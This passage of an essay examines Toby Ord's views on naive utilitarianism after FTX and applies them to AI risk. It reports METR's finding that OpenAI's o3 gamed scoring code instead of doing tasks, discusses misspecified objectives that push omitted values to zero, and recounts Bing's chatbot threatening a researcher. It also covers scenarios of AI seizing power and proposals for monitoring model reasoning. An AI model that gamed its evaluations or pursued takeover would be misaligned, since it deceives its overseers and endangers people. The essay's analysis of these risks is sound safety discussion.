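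It is also an account of what Bankman-Fried said he believed, which may not be what motivated him. Ord and Wiblin discussed simpler explanations. Bankman-Fried had become a billionaire very young, people who wanted to do good looked up to him, and he may have been too proud or ashamed to start again from nothing. Ord mentioned evidence that people at FTX took stimulants, which can make someone more willing to take risks. Wiblin pointed out that many people share Bankman-Fried's philosophy and would never take customers' money, and that similar scandals have happened at other financial firms. He suspected the decision was simply a mistake, because he couldn't see how anyone who wanted to do good would have recommended it. Ord agreed that it might be too clever to connect an unusual fraud with unusual moral beliefs.

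These explanations are compatible with naive utilitarianism, though. A proud man who is afraid of losing everything is likely to overestimate the chance that one more bet will save him. A firm rule against touching customers' deposits will stop him anyway, but if he has rejected such rules, he can rely only on an estimate that pride has distorted. Ellison's testimony makes it likely that Bankman-Fried's philosophy removed a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the philosophy was his motive.

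Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk was a further problem. In an interview with Wiblin in early 2022, he argued that it would take at least $100 billion to run out of good ways to spend money on the world's problems. Wiblin suggested that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried said he completely agreed.

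The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who stakes everything on a 51% chance to double their money ends up, on average, with 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times what they had. But suppose the good done grows with the square root of the money, so that four times the money does twice the good. The bet then does, on average, only 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72 times as much good as not betting. Someone who makes the bet ten times in a row has about one chance in 840 of having anything left.

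How much this matters depends on what other people are giving. Under the same square-root assumption, a donor who holds less than about 8% of all the money for a cause should take the bet, because losing that money would barely change the total. Ord estimated that Bankman-Fried had roughly doubled the money committed to the movement's causes, so he held about half of it. For a donor of that size, the bet would reduce the expected good by about 3%, before counting any harm to the people whose money he was using. Ord also thought that Bankman-Fried's actual bets probably lost money on average. If so, even someone indifferent to risk should have refused them.

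Ellison described a more extreme attitude, testifying that Bankman-Fried said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. Diminishing returns to money can't explain what is wrong with that bet, because it is a bet on how good the world will be. A critic has to reject either how he valued the outcomes or the rule of maximising expected value. Ord says expected value is probably the dominant theory of choice under risk, but he thinks more cautious theories have some credibility too.

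### Would more attention to character have helped?

People in effective altruism had heard this kind of advice before FTX collapsed. In *The Precipice*, Ord had warned against acting without integrity, and *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* (Tench, 2017) had urged them to follow norms such as honesty and cooperation with "extraordinary fidelity". Wiblin worried that people who like such advice already follow it, while the 1% most inclined to do something bad ignore it.

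Ord replied that clear norms also help everyone else decide whom to follow, promote or work for. He would ask for less proof for these decisions than for an accusation, so that people could tell a friend who was thinking of joining someone's organisation that they weren't sure about that person's integrity. Ord himself had thought of Bankman-Fried as someone who might cut corners, but not as someone who would rob people of their life savings. In hindsight, he said, that impression was perhaps enough reason to be substantially more cautious.

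Success can also put reckless people in charge. Wiblin argued that those who reach the top of business or politics have often taken big gambles that happened to pay off, then credited their own brilliance. Ord added that it may be easier to get into the top one in a million through one-in-10,000 luck than through one-in-a-million ability. He suggested marking people down for the risks they took, as he believed trading firms try to do with their staff. Wiblin wanted naturally cautious people, who would never gamble their way to promotion, to take part in decisions that could do serious harm.

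Selecting for caution has its own dangers. Wiblin mentioned that the writer Jennifer Pahlka describes American government departments that promote people for following procedure, so those who care whether it makes sense get frustrated and leave. Ord's advice to stick to inherited rules could fail in the same way if people stopped asking what the rules were for.

Two commenters on the February talk had expected a broader view of what the movement should change, and a third said Ord had missed a chance to discuss wider issues, including governance. The third commenter argued that nobody tries to stop crime just by encouraging good character, and that evidence of Bankman-Fried's bad character had apparently existed but hadn't averted the disaster. In a note posted with the text of the talk, Ord had already said that he didn't consider character the most important improvement and was excited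 about proposals to reform institutions, governance and funding. He had chosen character because he knew the subject, had seen little discussion of it, and thought everyone in the movement could work on it.

That explains his choice of topic, but his own model is a strong reason to care about governance. If nobody can reliably tell who has a negative multiplier, organisations should limit how much raw impact any one person controls. An independent custodian for customers' deposits would have made the fraud harder, whether Bankman-Fried acted out of pride, error or philosophy.

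Such checks are especially useful against a utilitarian who follows moral rules only for appearances. Ord says the rules are an essential part of any consistent utilitarianism. Following them only when others are watching is itself a decision procedure, and it tends to produce bad outcomes. But someone convinced that nobody will find out can reply that breaking the rule would be best this time, and by the criterion of rightness they may be correct.

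One commenter on the talk argued that people can treat their rules as useful rather than sacred and still be easy to work with if they are open about it. But customers who leave deposits with an exchange need someone who won't reconsider whether to take the money, even in the rare case where taking it would do the most good. A consequentialist can have excellent reasons to become that person, and will then sometimes act wrongly by their own theory.

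## What does the argument imply for work on AI and other existential risks?

Ord told 80,000 Hours that over-optimisation is also one of the arguments for expecting AI to be dangerous. Developers might try to put everything that matters into a powerful AI system's goal, but leave something out or get the balance between two things wrong. The system may then work better and better for a while before causing a catastrophe as it optimises completely. People who push a goal too far usually get tired or start to worry about what their friends think, but an AI system might not do either.

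### A goal with something left out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They model a person who values several things, an AI system whose objective includes only some of them, and a world with limited resources, where more of one thing eventually means less of another. Under their assumptions, if the system keeps raising its score on that objective, everything missing from the objective eventually falls to its lowest possible level.

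Suppose a system divides 100 units of resources between health, which is in its objective, and freedom, which isn't. People value each at the square root of the resources it gets.

| Resources for health | Resources for freedom | System's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The score rises at every step, while the value to people rises and then falls. The last ten units add only 0.5 to the score and reduce the value to people by about 2.6. Ord says that easing off maximising a little makes a strategy much more robust, and a system that stopped at 90 would avoid the worst of the damage. But the best division was 50–50, so easing off slightly doesn't make up for an objective that omits half of what people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting people revise the objective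 along the way, or having the system leave alone whatever the objective doesn't cover.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has found real models raising a score at the expense of the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suspected that the gap arose partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When researchers asked o3 ten times whether one of these tricks was what the user had wanted, it answered no each time.

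Nothing was at stake in these tests, so they are weak evidence about catastrophes. Ord found it promising that language models learn from human writing, because, as the AI researcher Stuart Russell has pointed out, novels are full of people judging one another's behaviour. But the o3 result suggests that a model can learn what people want from that text and still pursue a high score instead.

### When the stakes seem to justify anything

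Ord applied this warning to people in *The Precipice*, two years before FTX collapsed. He wrote that when something immensely important is at stake and others are slow to act, people feel licensed to do whatever it takes. He told them never to give in to that feeling, because "a single person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause".

The temptation comes from the size of the stakes. Ord has since pointed out that a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than the Second World War caused, even without counting future generations. Cutting the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would save about 80,000 lives in expectation, and almost any lie or theft seems minor by comparison.

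However, the same stakes are also a reason not to tell the lie, because a scandal that sets back the work would lead to more deaths in expectation. If exposure would do 100 times as much harm as success would do good, the lie does more good than harm in expectation only when the chance of exposure is below about 1%. The person who wants to tell the lie is badly placed to judge that chance.

AI companies face a similar temptation. The reasoning is that if a careful company slows down, a less careful one will build the same dangerous system first. Each company can sincerely believe it is the careful one, and then they all go faster than any of them would like.

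The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, worries about people at these companies for a different reason. He argues that utilitarians among them picture a universe full of blissful AIs and might gamble with human extinction to get it. One example of the reasoning he fears is a post on the effective altruism forum, *The standard case for delaying AI*, which argues that consistent utilitarians concerned with the long-term future have no inherent preference for humans over highly intelligent AIs, though its author still thinks human extinction would be terrible.

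Several people replied to Hendrycks in a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One pointed out that even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs has to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal rather than anyone's wellbeing. Another said utilitarians might doubt that AIs can have wellbeing at all, or might expect them to suffer. A third complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes, when impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves.

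The point about alignment is a good reason for a utilitarian to be careful, but it doesn't settle what they should do once they think alignment is solved. If they are sure that happy AIs would be as good as happy people, they would in principle see no loss in replacing humanity. Ord's doubts about relying on one moral theory apply fully here, since the loss would be permanent if the theory were wrong.

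He also has an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's theory of value. In 2026 he argued that ordinary standards of evidence should apply to anyone who imposes enormous risks on strangers, and that Silicon Valley shouldn't decide for everyone while most people have hardly thought about the question. He thinks it would be very hard to justify building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, unless at least half of humanity wanted it.

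How many people at AI companies think the way Hendrycks fears is a separate question. The person who started the forum discussion thought it fair to say that some effective altruists sometimes do, while one commenter had the impression that the movement is almost obsessively worried about extinction. Neither remark is much evidence about people at AI companies.

### Aiming for somewhere to choose from

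Even people with good motives could do great damage by steering the whole future towards one idea of the good. An essay published by 80,000 Hours argues that the best possible world by one moral theory might be badly defective, or worse than nothing, by another. It also argues that common sense is a good guide to ordinary decisions but a poor one to grand plans for the universe. So Ord's advice to stay close to common-sense morality can rule out fraud as a way to reach a better future, but it gives little help in deciding what that future should contain.

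William MacAskill, a philosopher who founded Giving What We Can with Ord, suggests not deciding yet. In an interview recorded in February 2026, he told Wiblin that philosophers' utopias quickly start to look dystopian, and that fixing obvious problems one at a time could mean missing a threat to humanity's existence. He wants society to aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which it can steer itself towards something truly good. He compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which set up a process for making decisions and left room to experiment.

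For the same reason, MacAskill wants power to stay spread out. He thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and that someone with total power loses the criticism from equals that might correct them. Many people who worry about existential risk would rather have fewer powerful actors, so that fewer could build something catastrophic. MacAskill doesn't think this is unreasonable. He has worked on plans for a group of democracies to build superintelligence together, and he admits there is a "huge tension" between that and his fear of concentrated power. He argues that one democracy might well turn authoritarian, but five are unlikely to do so at once.

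MacAskill also wants AI systems to be less like maximisers. Suppose a misaligned system has a 50% chance of seizing the world economy, which he values at roughly a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, people would have to offer it more than $500 trillion for it to prefer a deal to rebellion. He proposes training systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that they prefer a modest guaranteed sum to a gamble on a much larger one.

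A little risk aversion wouldn't achieve much. A system that values money at its square root would still refuse anything less than $250 trillion. A system would accept $1 million only if that first million gave it about half of all the satisfaction it could get from money. It would also have to believe that people will pay. MacAskill acknowledges that no court would enforce such a contract today, and that a system might suspect the offer was a test.

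### Regret and impact

Ord seems to recommend maximising after all in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded on 2 July 2026. It lists 14 mistakes about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, including choosing a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact.

Ord describes someone who could spend five years building an institution but fears that advanced AI will arrive first and make it pointless. They imagine feeling like a chump, so they choose something that will produce results sooner. Ord replies that this risk might reduce the longer project's expected value by 20% or even 50%, which is a small loss if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. Even with a 50% loss and only a tenfold advantage, the longer project still has five times the expected value of the shorter one.

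Most of this fits what he said in 2023. He objected to pursuing the last few per cent of a single goal, but he wanted people to notice differences as large as tenfold. Neither project requires anyone to deceive or harm others. But he also gave some credibility to theories that are more cautious than expected value, and someone who accepts one of those could reasonably prefer the surer project.

Ord wants governments and the AI safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each plausible AI timeline, while individuals work where they have the best opportunities. The movement as a whole can then be cautious even if each member prepares for only one timeline.

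Ord still warns about integrity. He told Wiblin that he worries about companies sacrificing their principles to please whoever is in government, and about safety advocates doing the same to please whichever company is ahead. His median date for transformative AI is 2038. He defines this as systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. If he is right about the date, the politicians and companies that people are now trying to please may have lost their power by then.

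### How the episode's judgements on AI have aged

*The Precipice* also covers pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war. In a later interview, Ord told 80,000 Hours that nuclear war seemed a more realistic possibility than it had in 2019, but that AI had changed the most.

Wiblin began the 2023 discussion by saying that Ord had given a 1-in-10 chance of humanity going extinct because of AI. Ord corrected him, saying the figure was for existential catastrophe, which includes futures where AI systems keep some people alive to study them or to have them maintain the computers. The figure covered the next hundred years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, now puts the chance of extinction alone at more than 10% within a decade, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*,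 gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI.

Those are the views of two worried people, but *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a broader 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. More than half of them gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That wording is close to Ord's definition, so his estimate doesn't look unusual by comparison.

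Some people are still sceptical that AI itself will kill us all. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others. Ord partly agrees, and said in 2023 that his book hadn't been clear enough about misuse, such as a dictator using AI surveillance to stay in power permanently.

Ord's main source of comfort in 2023 was that AI progress had shifted to language models that only responded to text. The scenarios that frightened him most involved agents, systems that act in the world to achieve a goal. That comfort has largely gone. Even then, he noticed that OpenAI was letting people build agents out of GPT-4. The o3 model that METR caught gaming its scores was working as an agent on research and software tasks. Franzen reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay that AI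 could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

METR also tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In July 2026 Ord said that even if this trend continues, nobody knows what task length would amount to general intelligence. He added that the recent leaps were mostly in fields like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, whereas an AI learning to run a café profitably would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. These points suggest that general intelligence may be some way off, but an agent can pursue a badly chosen goal without it.

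Ord had seen only incremental progress on alignment, and he was right to be disappointed. Hubinger says Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Luckily, today's models reason in ordinary language before they answer, so researchers can read much of their thinking. Ord considers this an extraordinary safety advantage and wants a ban on developing models whose reasoning people can't monitor.

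Ord has visited DeepMind for most of a decade, and in 2023 he was generally impressed by DeepMind and Anthropic, though he wished both would slow down. OpenAI worried him more because it was moving faster. He was harshest about Microsoft, whose Bing chatbot declared its love for one journalist and threatened to kill Seth Lazar, an AI ethics researcher. Microsoft responded mainly by limiting the length of conversations. Ord accepted that the chatbot may only have been playacting, but he thought a company would need a long run of launches without such problems before anyone should trust it with something really dangerous.

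Ord's relative confidence in Anthropic is harder to share now. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that neither company was acting responsibly and both were gambling with people's lives.

### Slowing down together

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei, the head of one of the leading AI companies, called for a slowdown. He asked companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the development of the most advanced models, and to let in more outside observers. Ord had hoped for something like this in 2023. He thought the main players might all agree to go slower, provided each could verify that the others were being careful too.

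Ord warned in 2023, however, that competitors who promised each other not to race might breach antitrust law, because customers would wait longer for new products. American courts have been unsympathetic to such promises even when they are made for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

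A company can slow down by itself, but the cooperation Amodei wants depends on an agreement between competitors. Ord thought companies could avoid the problem through regulation or an industry body with proper membership standards. Regulation looks safer, because companies are allowed to lobby together for a law that slows them all down.

Lobbying of that kind makes people suspicious. In 2023 some critics said that AI executives warned of extinction only to create hype, and Ord wrongly predicted that this argument would seem sensible only briefly. More than three years later, Alexander was still answering people who thought the companies wanted regulations that would shut out their competitors. Alexander points out that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. As a safeguard, Ord proposed giving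 industry about a tenth of the seats in any discussion of regulation and very little power over the result.

Ord also said in 2023 that people worried about AI had put too little effort into governance because they wrongly thought it was hopeless. He now favours a moratorium on superintelligence over a pause, because under a moratorium development would resume only if society decided there was a compelling case for it. He concedes that a moratorium could provoke a backlash, or leave many companies waiting just below the limit with growing stocks of chips. But it could also become normal and get easier to maintain, as has happened with the moratorium on human cloning, which most researchers don't want to attempt.

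A treaty would need both the United States and China to take part. Some strategists would prefer the United States to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate China, but Ord thinks they forget that China would have a strong reason to attack before that happened. He doesn't accept that a treaty would be impossible to verify, since many of the people who say so have thought about it for less than a day. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted proof that the other was giving up bombers. Eventually someone suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them.
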